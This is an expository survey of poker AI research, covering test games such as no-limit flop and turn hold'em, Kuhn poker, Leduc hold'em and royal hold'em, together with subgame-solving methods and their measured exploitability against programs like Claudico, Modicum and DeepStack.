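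The workshop paper counts the betting sequences that lead to a decision, which provides a way to check the two NLFH estimates. The small game has 9 before the flop and 48 on it, and the large game has 30 before the flop and 172 on it. The two papers evidently used the same games, because they report identical exploitability for the same starting strategies.

The number of actions on the flop follows from the number of decisions. Suppose n betting sequences reach the flop and the flop has D decisions. Each sequence leads to two decisions with no bet to face, one for the first player and one for the second player after a check, so 2n decisions allow a check. The other D − 2n decisions each follow a different bet or raise, and each allows a fold and a call. This gives 2n checks, D − 2n bets and raises, and 2(D − 2n) folds and calls, for a total of 3D − 4n actions. In limit hold'em, 7 sequences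 reach the flop and there are 70 decisions, so the formula gives 210 − 28 = 182, which matches Johanson's count.

Every decision before the flop except the first offers exactly one call or check that ends the round. If none of these actions leaves a player all-in, 8 sequences reach the flop in small NLFH and 29 in large NLFH. The formula gives 3 × 48 − 4 × 8 = 112 actions in the small game and 3 × 172 − 4 × 29 = 400 in the large one. Both results fall between the estimates for decimal and binary gigabytes, which supports the assumption of one 8-byte number per action.

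The 35 GB reported for NLTH is harder to explain. If players could make one bet per round and choose between two sizes, five betting sequences would lead from each round to the next, so 25 would reach the turn. Each would lead to 14 actions there, or 350 in total, and the strategy would take about 155 GB, more than four times the reported size. Either NLTH restricts the betting further in some rounds, or the 35 GB does not include a number for every action.

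The "no-limit" in these games' names reflects their origin more than their betting. Small NLFH has fewer betting actions on the flop than limit hold'em, and large NLFH has about twice as many. On the turn, NLTH has about a twentieth as many as limit hold'em.

These compact sizes also depend on code written for poker. *LeAct* (2026) reports an attempt to list every information set of the limit-betting flop game with OpenSpiel, a general-purpose library of games. The process used up 1.5 TB of memory before it finished. Johanson's counts imply that a table of canonical hands for the same two rounds of limit hold'em would take about 1.9 GB.

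### Why removing rounds is not enough

If NLFH had kept all the bet sizes of HUNL, a strategy for it would have been too large to store. By Johanson's count, the flop alone would have 3.93 × 10^127 canonical infoset-actions. Even a game that ended after the first round would be too large, with about 10^98.

Larger chips would not solve the problem either. In the 2009 competition game, where a big blind is only 2 chips, the first betting round, before the flop, has 1.13 × 10^22 canonical infoset-actions. Storing them at 8 bytes each would take about 90 billion terabytes.

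Restricting the bets without removing any rounds would work better, but the result would still be large. The river has 2.43 billion canonical hands, 44 times as many as the turn. With only 79 betting actions per hand, as estimated for the turn in NLTH, the river would take about 1.5 terabytes. It would probably take more, because each extra round of betting multiplies the number of sequences.

Johanson proposed a different compromise in 2013. His test game also has two rounds and keeps every legal bet size, but it uses only the 20 cards from ten to ace and stacks of 10 big blinds. It has about 7,760 canonical hands on the flop and 57,616 betting actions for each, which makes 447 million infoset-actions. That is close to the 500 million implied by the 4 GB for large NLFH, which uses the full deck but restricts bet sizes.

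### Exact best responses and the value of the game

Johanson also set out criteria for a small no-limit research game. Researchers must be able to compute exact best responses, and preferably equilibria. The game should keep several rounds, a large deck, five-card hands and stacks deep enough that players cannot do well just by folding or going all-in. Strategies built on crude betting abstractions should lose heavily to a best response, so that improvements are easy to see.

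NLFH and NLTH meet the requirement for exact best responses. To find a best response to a fixed strategy, a program works backwards from the end of the game:

1. At every possible ending, it calculates what each of its own hands would win on average against the opponent's range.
2. Where the opponent acts, it combines the values of the opponent's possible actions, weighted by how often the fixed strategy takes them.
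3. Where the best responder acts, it keeps the most valuable action for each hand.
4. Where new public cards appear, it averages over them.

An exact best response can be computed in a single pass through the game. Finding an equilibrium takes many passes, and *Depth-limited solving for imperfect-information games* estimates that it requires roughly 1,000 times as much computation as a best response in large games. Researchers can therefore solve NLFH once and then test many other strategies with little computation. In HUNL they can do the same only for small parts of the game, such as the two turn subgames on which *Abstraction Agent* (2026) reports exact results.

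The computed exploitability is exact only under the rules of the shortened game, because the best response can use only the permitted bets. A strategy with zero exploitability in NLFH might lose badly to an opponent who could bet three times the pot.

Brown and Sandholm found that with perfect play in NLFH, the player in the small blind, who is also the dealer, wins about 37 mbb/hand (3.7 chips) from the player in the big blind. They do not say which version of NLFH this figure is for. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full NLFH game gave nearly the same value, 35 mbb/hand, even though its strategies were poor.

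The dealer has a larger advantage in limit hold'em, about 89 mbb/hand. One likely reason is that the dealer acts second in three rounds of that game instead of one, though the different bet sizes could also matter.

Because the game's value is known, researchers can measure the exploitability of each seat's strategy separately. Suppose a strategy for the big blind loses 60 mbb/hand to a best response. Even a perfect strategy would lose 37 from that seat, so its exploitability is 23 mbb/hand.

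### What the shortened games keep and lose

Both games open much like full no-limit hold'em, with the same 169 kinds of starting hand and 1,755 distinct flops. In small NLFH, 8 betting sequences reach the flop, giving 8 × 1,755 = 14,040 subgames there. Large NLFH has about 51,000. Each player must still plan for a whole range of hands, and the best strategy in one subgame can still depend on what the opponent could have won in another. The games therefore keep the difficulty that subgame solving is meant to address.

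The biggest loss in NLFH is that hands can no longer improve after the flop. Ann had four spades when she bet 400 chips on the flop, and 9 of the 47 cards she could not see were spades. In HUNL she had a 35% chance of making a flush by the river, so her bet could win immediately or build a pot that she might win later. Her chance would have been 19% in NLTH and zero in NLFH. The ranking of hands in NLFH is final once the flop is dealt, as it is on the river in HUNL. NLTH restores one round of betting on hands that may still change, but it needs about 32 times as much storage as small NLFH.

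Both games also remove most of the possible bet sizes. Ben, first to act on the flop, could have checked or bet any of 19,601 amounts. A player in NLFH or NLTH chooses from a handful of amounts at most, so these games cannot test how well a program would handle the full range of bets.

NLFH also requires less planning across rounds. When Ben called on the flop in HUNL, he had to consider that Ann might bet again on the turn and the river, with 19,300 chips still behind. In NLFH a call on the flop ends the hand, so he would only have had to compare the price of the call with his chance of already being ahead. A program that solves a subgame from the start of the flop in NLFH can likewise calculate to the end of the hand. In HUNL it would also have to allow for two more public cards and two more betting rounds, so a method could do well in NLFH and still be poor at estimating what happens in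 later rounds.

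## What experiments on flop and turn hold'em found

A program for HUNL usually starts from a blueprint, an approximate strategy for the whole game that researchers compute in advance, normally by solving an abstraction. During play it can improve on the blueprint through subgame solving, which computes a finer strategy for the subgame that play has reached. The best strategy there depends on what the opponent could have won elsewhere, so every method has to use some information from the blueprint about the rest of the game. Brown and Sandholm compared several methods in no-limit flop hold'em (NLFH) and no-limit turn hold'em (NLTH), where they could compute exactly how exploitable the resulting strategies were.

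### The methods applied to Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm explain the methods with a game called Coin Toss. Player 1 sees how a coin landed and either sells it or plays. If Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Brown and Sandholm add a third option for Player 2, forfeiting, which pays Player 1 $1 either way. Forfeiting is never better than guessing, but a poor blueprint might include it.

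In the example blueprint, Player 1 plays 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads 50% of the time, guesses tails 25% and forfeits 25%. Against this Player 2, Player 1 earns an average of $0 by playing with heads and $0.50 by playing with tails. Player 1's best response is therefore to sell with heads for $0.50 and play with tails, which averages $0.50 a game. An optimal Player 2 would hold that average to zero, so the blueprint's exploitability is $0.50.

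**Unsafe solving** is the simplest method. The program uses the blueprint and Bayes' rule to calculate both players' ranges at the start of the subgame, then solves the subgame assuming those ranges are correct. Under the blueprint in Coin Toss, when Player 1 plays, the coin is heads 0.75/(0.75 + 0.50) = 60% of the time, so the method has Player 2 always guess heads. Player 1 can then sell every heads and play every tails, for an average of $0.75. Unsafe solving can therefore produce a strategy worse than the blueprint, as it does here.

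**Resolving**, which Burch and colleagues introduced along with CFR-D, makes no assumption about how the opponent played earlier:

1. For each private hand the opponent could hold, the program calculates what a best response to the blueprint would win in the subgame.
2. It adds a choice at the start of the subgame. The opponent can opt out and take that amount, or enter.
3. It solves the enlarged subgame and uses its own half of the solution.

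The program could hold every opposing hand to its opt-out value by following the blueprint, so a solution never lets any hand win more than before. Resolving is therefore safe, meaning it cannot make the overall strategy more exploitable. In Coin Toss, opting out pays $0 for heads and $0.50 for tails. Player 2 can meet both limits by guessing heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time. The blueprint already does this, so resolving may return it unchanged, including its forfeits. It may also return a strategy that guesses heads and tails half the time each, which is half as exploitable.

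**Maxmargin solving** picks the strategy whose smallest margin across all hands is as large as possible. The margin is the improvement for a hand, meaning how far its value falls below the opt-out value. With this method, Player 2 in Coin Toss guesses heads 5/8 of the time and tails 3/8, which lowers the value of playing by $0.25 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Exploitability falls to $0.375.

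**Reach solving** also considers mistakes the opponent must have made on the way to the subgame. Against the blueprint, a Player 1 who plays heads gives up the $0.50 from selling, and Brown and Sandholm call such a loss a gift. Player 2 can let playing heads become worth $0.50 without giving Player 1 a reason to do it, and can concentrate on tails. The program adds the gift to the opt-out value for heads, which makes both opt-outs $0.50. Maxmargin then splits the guesses evenly, for an exploitability of $0.25. The optimal strategy of 25% heads and 75% tails also stays within the new limits, though maxmargin does not select it. (In their passage on this example, Brown and Sandholm print the two optimal percentages the wrong way round.)

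A program applies its method to whichever subgame comes up, which amounts to applying it to all of them, so it must not use the same gift more than once. Brown and Sandholm describe a version of Coin Toss in which a public coin toss after the decision to play leads to one of two identical subgames. If Player 2 changed strategy in only one subgame, playing heads could safely be worth $1 there, because Player 1 would reach it only half the time. If Player 2 made the same change in both, Player 1 would win $1 by playing heads but only $0.50 by selling. The program therefore has to divide the gift between the subgames, for example by allowing $0.50 in each.

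With **estimated values**, the program does not compare its new strategy with the blueprint, which is a low standard if the blueprint is poor. Instead, it sets each opt-out to an estimate of what the hand would win if both players played well. In Coin Toss the correct values are $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails, and only the optimal strategy meets both limits. The result now depends on the estimates, so it is no longer guaranteed to be safe. If the estimate for tails were −$0.30, resolving could produce a strategy that guesses heads 35% of the time, with an exploitability of $0.10.

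| Method in Coin Toss | Player 2 guesses heads | Player 2 guesses tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 25% | $0.50 |
| Unsafe | 100% | 0% | $0.75 |
| Resolving | at least 50% | at least 25% | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 37.5% | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | 50% | 50% | $0.25 |
| Resolving with correct estimates | 25% | 75% | $0 |

### Grouped hands

In their first experiment, Brown and Sandholm computed blueprints that grouped similar hands in the last betting round and kept all hands separate before it. They applied each method to the subgames that begin when the flop appears in NLFH, or when the turn card appears in NLTH. They then calculated the exploitability of the combined strategy against a best response that treated every hand separately. The table gives the results in mbb/hand.

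| Game | Groups | Blueprint | Unsafe | Resolving | Maxmargin | Resolving with estimates | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small NLFH | 200 | 88.7 | 14.7 | 60.2 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 9.6 |
| Small NLFH | 2,000 | 37.4 | 4.0 | 17.8 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Small NLFH | 30,000 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Large NLFH | 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 179.6 | 134.7 | 52.6 | 49.1 |
| Large NLFH | 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 101.7 | 77.9 | 41.9 | 37.2 |
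| Large NLFH | 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 | 19.5 | 30.1 | 8.8 |
| NLTH | 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 454.9 | 427.6 | 120.6 | 113.3 |
| NLTH | 2,000 | 465.1 | 86.0 | 321.5 | 299.6 | 89.4 | 83.2 |
| NLTH | 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 251.8 | 234.4 | 76.4 | 70.7 |

The method in the last column adds gifts and an allowance for errors in the estimates to resolving with estimates. It cut the blueprint's exploitability by 77% to 89% in all nine cases. The NLTH blueprint with 200 groups was barely better than folding every hand, which loses at most 750 mbb/hand, and subgame solving reduced its exploitability to 113.3 mbb/hand.

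Solving again during play reduced exploitability about as much as using a far more detailed blueprint. In small NLFH, a blueprint with 200 groups plus the full combination was exploitable for 9.6 mbb/hand, close to the 9.1 of a blueprint with 150 times as many groups and no subgame solving. In NLTH, the crude blueprint with solving was about a third as exploitable as the finest blueprint without it. The best NLTH result, 70.7 mbb/hand, is still more than the 50 mbb/hand that a professional aims to win.

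Gifts helped little when Brown and Sandholm divided them safely, because the flop alone leads to 1,755 different sets of public cards and most subgames do not use their share. In NLTH with 200 groups, safely divided gifts lowered maxmargin's exploitability only from 427.6 to 424.4. A version that did not divide them reached 333.4 but had a weaker guarantee. In one flop game, multiplying the safe gifts by about 1,000 gave the best result, but multiplying them by 100,000 did worse than using no gifts.

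The allowance for errors is meant to reduce a kind of overfitting. Suppose the opponent has two possible hands with estimated values of 1 and 10. One strategy would limit them to 0.99 and 9.99, and another to 1.01 and 0. A safe method picks the first strategy, because the second lets one hand exceed its estimate by 0.01. But if the estimates might be off by more than that, the second strategy is better. Brown and Sandholm therefore treat each opt-out value as a random draw from a normal distribution around the estimate. This change lowered exploitability in eight of the nine cases.

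However, they set the spread of that distribution using the gap between the blueprint's value for a hand and the hand's true best-response value in the game without grouping. They could calculate the true value in NLFH and NLTH, but nobody can in full HUNL. In these tests, the full combination therefore used information that a HUNL program would have to guess. Resolving with estimates alone does not need that information, and its results were nearly as good in most cases.

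### When unsafe solving fails

Unsafe solving did surprisingly well, beating maxmargin in eight of the nine cases and every other method in small NLFH with 2,000 or 30,000 groups. But in large NLFH with 30,000 groups, it raised exploitability from the blueprint's 41.4 mbb/hand to 396.8, nearly ten times as high.

Brown and Sandholm cite this as an example of the method's variability but do not trace the cause. One plausible cause is that several responses tend to be equally good against an opponent who plays well. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors in which one player moves first, in secret, and picks each move a third of the time. Every reply then averages zero, so a solver could return "always rock", which the first player could beat every time by switching to paper.

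According to this explanation, unsafe solving can be riskier with an accurate blueprint than with a crude one, because an accurate blueprint brings the opponent's range closer to the point of indifference. This fits the results in large NLFH, where unsafe solving improved the two cruder blueprints and made the finest much worse, but not those in small NLFH, where the finest blueprint gave the best result in the table. A researcher without access to exact best responses could not have told these two cases apart.

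### Why a poor strategy can give good values

Estimates from a bad blueprint can still be useful because the value of a game is much easier to get right than the strategy. The earlier river example with a pot-sized bet shows why. At equilibrium, Ann bluffs with 10 of her 60 losing hands, Ben calls half the time, and Ann averages 375 chips. If an abstraction gets Ben's calling right but makes Ann never bluff, her computed average is still 375, since bluffing and checking are worth the same to her when Ben calls half the time. But if Ben knew her strategy, he would fold to every bet and hold her to 250, so her strategy is exploitable for 125 chips.

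Errors of this kind do no harm when both players stay inside the abstraction, but a best response can exploit all of them. The tiny NLFH abstraction that valued the dealer's seat at 35 mbb/hand instead of 37 shows the same pattern. Brown and Sandholm found that, against a best response, its big-blind strategy lost 112 mbb/hand when a perfect one would lose 37, and its dealer strategy lost 21 when a perfect one would win 37.

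The estimated value of each hand was what the opponent could win with it against the blueprint while confined to the abstraction. In one case in the table, large NLFH with 30,000 groups, using these estimates did worse than the safe methods. Resolving with estimates left an exploitability of 30.1 mbb/hand, against 23.1 for ordinary resolving. The allowance for errors reduced it to 10.5, which suggests that a few inaccurate estimates had caused most of the exploitability.

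### How programs translate unexpected bets

The second experiment concerned bets that the blueprint does not include. Programs had usually handled these bets with action translation, which picks one of the two nearest listed sizes at random, using the formula given earlier, and plays the blueprint's response to that size.

If the blueprint lists bets of half the pot and the whole pot, the formula maps a bet of three quarters of the pot to the smaller one with probability (0.25 × 1.5)/(0.5 × 1.75) = 3/7, and to the larger one with probability 4/7. In the simple river game, Ben should call two thirds of half-pot bets and half of pot-sized bets. Mixing these in the proportions 3/7 and 4/7 gives a calling frequency of 4/7, the correct frequency for a bet of three quarters of the pot. The result matches because, as Ganzfried explains, the formula comes from solutions of simplified poker games.

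When a program translates an unlisted bet into a listed one, it plays the rest of the hand with a strategy for the wrong pot size. If the pot holds 1,000 chips and a player calls a bet of 750, the pot grows to 2,500, but the program continues with a strategy for a pot of 2,000 or 3,000. Later bets can add to the error. The opponent can also choose which hands to bet at the unlisted size, while the blueprint's response is designed for the range of a player who made a listed bet.

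Ganzfried describes two hands in which translation hurt Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon that played four professionals in 2015. In one, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded before the flop after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It needed about a 25% chance of winning to justify a call, and it had about 33% against the opponent's pair of nines. Translation had mapped a raise to a smaller size, so Claudico was playing as if it had put in only about 7,000.

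In the other hand, the opponent made a flop raise slightly smaller than the smallest raise in Claudico's abstraction. The formula had a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded a flush draw and a pair made with the highest public card, after committing about three quarters of its stack. Ganzfried argues that neither a different formula nor a different set of bet sizes would fix the problem, because an abstraction small enough to solve must leave large gaps between its bets.

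### Solving the bet that the opponent made

Nested subgame solving computes a response to an unlisted bet during play. In the version Brown and Sandholm call "inexpensive", the program builds a new subgame that starts right after the bet. It sets the opt-out for each opposing hand to the estimated value of holding that hand just before the bet, when the opponent could still choose among the listed sizes. Solving the subgame gives a response meant to make the unlisted bet no more profitable than the listed ones. The program adds this solution to its blueprint and repeats the process for any further unlisted bet.

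Unsafe solving cannot work this way, because the blueprint has no probability for the new bet, which is needed to calculate a range. It has to go back to the decision before the bet, add the new size as an option, and solve everything from there. This takes a lot of computation and can mean recomputing the whole game if the new bet is the first action.

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on the version of NLFH with bets of half, three quarters and all of the pot. One player's strategy came from a smaller game without the three-quarter bet, while the opponent could use all three sizes. They did not group any hands, so card abstraction did not affect the results.

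| Response to the unlisted bet | Exploitability (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Action translation | 1,465 |
| Resolving | 150.2 |
| Maxmargin with gifts, expensive version | 149.2 |
| Unsafe, expensive version | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | 122.0 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | 119.1 |

Translation lost almost twice as much as folding every hand, even though the unlisted bet was midway between two sizes that the program knew. The best form of nested solving was about one-twelfth as exploitable as translation. Which solving method was used mattered much less than whether one was used at all, and the version of maxmargin with gifts that needs less computation did better than the one that needs more. Maxmargin also beat resolving here, whereas Brown and Sandholm report that resolving does far better when the estimates come from grouped hands. They think the estimates in this experiment were quite accurate, which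 may explain the difference.

### Later tests in other games

Brown and Sandholm's exact results for NLFH and NLTH all come from one research group, at Carnegie Mellon. In 2026, Kubíček and colleagues, including Sandholm, tested the same methods on three smaller games: Leduc hold'em, the bidding game Goofspiel and Liar's dice. For each game, they used 25 blueprints from successive stages of CFR and 20 with random strategies. Unsafe solving again did well with poor blueprints, and its results got worse as the blueprints improved. The indifference argument predicts this pattern, and the results suggest that the failure in large NLFH was not an anomaly.

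Their results also weaken the case for maxmargin. Researchers had long regarded it as strictly better than resolving, since every maxmargin solution also solves the resolving problem. But maxmargin concentrates on the hands where the program can improve least on the blueprint, and those can be the wrong hands if the blueprint contains an error. In Coin Toss, for example, the maxmargin solution has an exploitability of $0.375, compared with $0.25 for the even split that resolving allows.

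Kubíček and colleagues propose a change to resolving that requires the opponent to enter the subgame with every hand at least a small fraction of the time, in proportion to the blueprint's range. This makes the program play sensibly even against hands that ought to opt out. The method is as safe as ordinary resolving, and in their tests it performed about as well as unsafe solving. It also beat maxmargin in Leduc hold'em. It does not repair every bad blueprint. In the Coin Toss example, it would stop Player 2 from forfeiting but lead Player 2 to guess heads 75% of the time, which is just as exploitable as the blueprint.

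Safety is also harder to achieve in practice than in theory. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* reports tests of resolving and unsafe solving with neural networks instead of tables, in Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship. All the methods improved highly exploitable blueprints, and resolving improved them most, but it slightly increased the exploitability of the strongest blueprints in Leduc and Goofspiel. The safety guarantee applies only to a fully solved subgame with correct opt-out values, and the networks had limited time and noisy estimates.

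### From the shortened games to HUNL

The main experiments were easier than HUNL because they allowed few bet sizes and their subgames always ran to the end of the hand. The one surprise bet tested was also mild, since an opponent in HUNL can bet ten times the pot.

Translating bets also led to large losses in HUNL. Lisý and Bowling tested a program with no card grouping and stacks of 100 big blinds, whose strategy included only two bet sizes, pot and all-in. A best response limited to the same bets won 90 mbb/hand against it. They then gave local best response, the program that searches for weaknesses, 56 actions in the last two rounds. It won at least 2,403 mbb/hand when the tested program translated each unlisted bet to a fixed size, and about 1,981 when the tested program chose between sizes at random. Both figures are lower bounds on what an opponent could win, and both exceed the 1,465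 found in NLFH.

The NLFH result for grouping hands does not carry over to HUNL in the same way. In NLFH the worst grouping cost 284 mbb/hand, far less than translation. In HUNL, Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, all of which grouped hands, and found that each could lose more than 3,180 mbb/hand. Local best response still won between 2,597 and 4,040 mbb/hand when its only bets were pot-sized or all-in, sizes the programs' abstractions almost always included. Translation therefore cannot account for most of these losses. The NLTH results had already pointed this way, since NLTH blueprints were much more exploitable than NLFH blueprints with similar numbers of groups.

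Fine distinctions between hands seem to matter less near the end of play. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) reports that in HUNL endgames, exploitability was 0.53% of the pot when the solver sorted hands into 20 groups by their chance of winning, and 0.19% with 200 groups. An endgame starts from given ranges, so these figures exclude mistakes from earlier rounds, which would add to the total over a whole hand.

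*Depth-limited solving for imperfect-information games*, from the same group as the original experiments, describes a program that stops solving at the end of a betting round, rather than the end of the hand, and lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the remaining play. In NLFH, the researchers tested its response to an opening bet of three quarters of the pot, which was not in its blueprint. The program did worse than translation when the opponent had only one strategy, but it did much better with more, and with 16 it came close to the result of including the bet in the blueprint from the start. The subgames were about 10,000 times smaller than ones that ran to the end of the hand.

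The same researchers then built a HUNL program called Modicum and measured how much real-time solving improved its play. Playing from its blueprint alone, Modicum lost 57 ± 13 mbb/hand to Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition, and 11 ± 8 to Slumbot. With depth-limited solving, it won 6 ± 5 against Baby Tartanian8 and 11 ± 9 against Slumbot. This is the most direct evidence that the gains carry over to the full game, because the blueprint was the same in both tests. However, match results do not measure how much exploitability fell. Libratus used nested solving from the turn onwards when it beat professionals in 2017, but that match did not separate the effect of solving from the quality of its blueprint. *DecisionHoldem* (2022) describes another HUNL program that adds safe depth-limited solving to an abstraction-based blueprint, and reports wins over Slumbot and OpenStack.

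DeepStack provides support from a different group. Moravčík and colleagues based it on a modified form of resolving, which had beaten maxmargin in their early tests. DeepStack solves a new subgame from the actual pot at every decision, so it never translates a bet. Local best response lost at least 383 mbb/hand to it in every setting they tried, after winning thousands from the competition programs. However, a failed attack does not prove that a strategy is sound. Local best response also lost 536 mbb/hand to Lisý and Bowling's ungrouped program when limited to that program's own bets, although an exact best response won 90 in the same setting.

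## Other small poker games and endgames used as tests

No-limit flop hold'em (NLFH) and no-limit turn hold'em (NLTH) shrink HUNL by removing betting rounds and most bet sizes. Other test games remove most of the deck, fix the size of every bet, or start near the end of a hand. These omissions limit what researchers can learn. For example, they can't study how to group similar hands in a game with three cards.

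### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn published Kuhn poker in 1950. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player checks or bets one chip, and after a check the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can only call or fold, and the higher card wins a showdown. Each of the two players can hold any one of the three cards and may have to act in two situations with it, so the game has 12 information sets.

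The complete solution fits in a small table, where α is any number from 0 to 1/3:

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens | bets with probability α | checks | bets with probability 3α |
| First player faces a bet after checking | folds | calls with probability α + 1/3 | calls |
| Second player acts after a check | bets with probability 1/3 | checks | bets |
| Second player faces a bet | folds | calls with probability 1/3 | calls |

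The first player therefore has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, while the second has only one. The betting and calling frequencies follow from the formulas in the earlier river example. With a pot of 2 and a bet of 1, a quarter of all bets should be bluffs, and the first player bets three kings for every jack. The second player should call a bluff two thirds of the time. When the first player bets a jack, the second player is equally likely to hold the queen or the king, and calls with every king and a third of the queens, which makes two thirds.

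At equilibrium the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the second player never bluffed with the jack, the first player could fold every queen to a bet, always bet the king, and win 1/18 instead. Never bluffing is therefore exploitable for 1/9 of a chip per hand.

Kuhn poker is useful for catching programming errors because its solution is known. *GPU-CFR* (2026) presents a fast version of CFR for graphics processors. Its reference solver matched the game library OpenSpiel on Kuhn poker to within 10^-9 after 1, 10 and 100 iterations. A match like this is good evidence that the code is correct, but little evidence of how well the method will handle public cards, raises or large ranges, which Kuhn poker lacks.

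### Leduc hold'em

Leduc hold'em adds a public card and a second round of betting. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the public card appears after the first round. A player who pairs it wins the showdown, and otherwise the higher card wins. Bets and raises are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most one bet and one raise per round, so a player can lose no more than 13 chips.

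In Leduc, a weak hand can become the best one, and a player has to plan for a later round. This makes it the smallest common game in which researchers can test subgame solving or the grouping of hands, as Burch and colleagues and Kubíček and colleagues did. But a range in Leduc has only three probabilities, one for each rank, compared with up to 1,326 in hold'em. Good play in Leduc is also weak evidence of good play in the full game. *PokerSkill* makes this criticism of Suspicion-Agent, an earlier poker agent based on GPT-4, which its developers tested only on Leduc.

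The company Softmax combines small games with full hold'em in OS Poker, an online competition in which contestants write prompts for the language model Claude. The competition measures exact exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc, and also runs no-limit hold'em with two and with six players. One of the scripted opponents plays the Kuhn equilibrium with α = 1/6, betting a jack one time in six and a king half the time. A single rating covers all four games, so it mixes skill at three-card Kuhn with skill at hold'em.

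### Royal hold'em and the three criteria

In 2013 Johanson wanted a small game on which researchers could measure the damage done by restricting bet sizes. He set three criteria for it. Exact best responses had to be easy to compute, and it would be "very convenient" if equilibria were too. The third was similarity to no-limit hold'em, on which he expected to have to compromise.

Johanson proposed royal hold'em, a two-round game that uses only the 20 cards from ten to ace. The blinds are 1 and 2 chips and the stacks are 20. There are 190 possible private hands, or 25 after merging equivalent suits. The game has 4.47 × 10^8 canonical infoset-actions, so CFR needs about 7 GB of memory. Johanson considered larger games that would need 256 GB, but only the largest research groups could have solved them.

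Royal hold'em lets an opponent choose from the full range of bet sizes, so unlike NLFH, it can test how a program responds to all of them. Computing an exact best response will reveal any bet that the program handles badly.

The game differs considerably from full hold'em. Five cards from five ranks must either include a pair or form a straight, so nobody can finish with just a high card. Any flush is a royal flush. Straights make up 6.6% of five-card hands, compared with 0.4% in the full deck, according to the hand counts in *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (Goykhman, 2018). The stacks are also only 10 big blinds, and going all-in or folding before the flop works well when stacks are short. Johanson left open whether the game was "interesting" enough. He wanted simple all-in strategies to lose both to a best response and to an equilibrium, and suggested deeper stacks if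 they did not.

### Flop hold'em with fixed bets

Flop Hold'em Poker (FHP), the fixed-bet game in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, keeps the full deck. The paper introduced Deep CFR, which replaces CFR's table of regrets with a neural network. *DREAM* (2020) gives the full rules of FHP. The blinds are 50 and 100 chips, every raise adds 100, and each round allows at most three raises. Three public cards are dealt after the first round of betting, and the players compare their five-card hands after the second.

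FHP and NLFH have similar names but very different stakes. A player in FHP can lose at most 7 big blinds, by putting in 400 chips before the flop and 300 on it. In the version of NLFH that Brown and Sandholm used to test unexpected bets, a player can lose 81 big blinds with one raise before the flop and three pot-sized bets after it. An exploitability of 50 mbb/hand is therefore a much larger share of the possible loss in FHP than in NLFH.

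Two other games have confusingly similar names. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) uses 5-Flop Hold'em Poker, which has the same betting as FHP but five public cards on the flop, so there are 108 times as many possible flops. Goykhman's "flop poker" has a single round of betting, before the public cards appear.

FHP has more than 10^12 game states and 10^9 information sets, while the Deep CFR network has 98,948 parameters, so it cannot memorise the game and has to generalise between similar situations. The researchers compared Deep CFR with NFSP, an earlier neural method, and with the best methods for grouping hands. *Model-free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* (2020) also tests neural methods on FHP.

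FHP is small enough to solve without a neural network. Applying Johanson's method to the rules in *DREAM* gives about 72 million canonical information sets and 180 million infoset-actions, so ordinary CFR could solve the game in about 3 GB of memory. Researchers can therefore test a network by comparing it with an exact answer. But FHP cannot test how a program chooses bet sizes or responds to unusual ones, which is the main difficulty in the no-limit game.

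### How researchers specify an endgame

An endgame keeps the full deck and the real hand rankings but skips the early betting. To define one, researchers must fix the public cards, the pot, the remaining stacks, both players' ranges and the allowed bets. For the last round of Ann and Ben's hand, the public cards are K♠ 8♠ 3♥ J♣ 6♦, the pot is 1,400 chips and each player has 19,300 left. Each range is a list of probabilities for the 1,081 hands that the other 47 cards can make. The allowed bets could be half the pot, the whole pot and all-in.

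The ranges normally come from earlier play, so an endgame needs them as an input. A solver that treats them as fixed can find an exact equilibrium of the endgame, but this approach makes the same assumption as unsafe subgame solving and carries the same risk.

Changing any of the five inputs creates a different game, which can be much smaller, as the two endgames in *GPU-CFR* show. In the river endgame, the public cards are K♠ J♠ T♥ 7♦ 2♣, the pot is 20 and the stacks are 100. The turn endgame starts with the first four of those cards and includes all 44 possible rivers. Each player has only 12 possible hands there, which makes 131 pairs of hands that don't share a card. A river endgame with full ranges has 1,081 × 990 = 1,070,190 such pairs. The small ranges keep the calculation manageable, but a speed measured on them may not hold for full ranges.

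### Turn endgame hold'em

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) tested the program ReBeL on turn endgame hold'em. Both players automatically check or call in the first two rounds of this game, so their decisions begin on the turn, with 200 chips in the pot. The researchers allowed at most nine actions per decision and varied the bet and stack sizes during training. They measured exploitability on a single board, 3♠ 7♥ T♦ K♠, with stacks of 20,000 chips.

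ReBeL learns through self-play to estimate the value of a situation from the public cards, the bets and both players' ranges. These estimates let it stop searching before the end of the hand. In turn endgame hold'em, it became about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 iterations of ordinary CFR on the whole game. The researchers note that top poker programs typically run between 100 and 1,000 iterations, so this accuracy is respectable but not exceptional.

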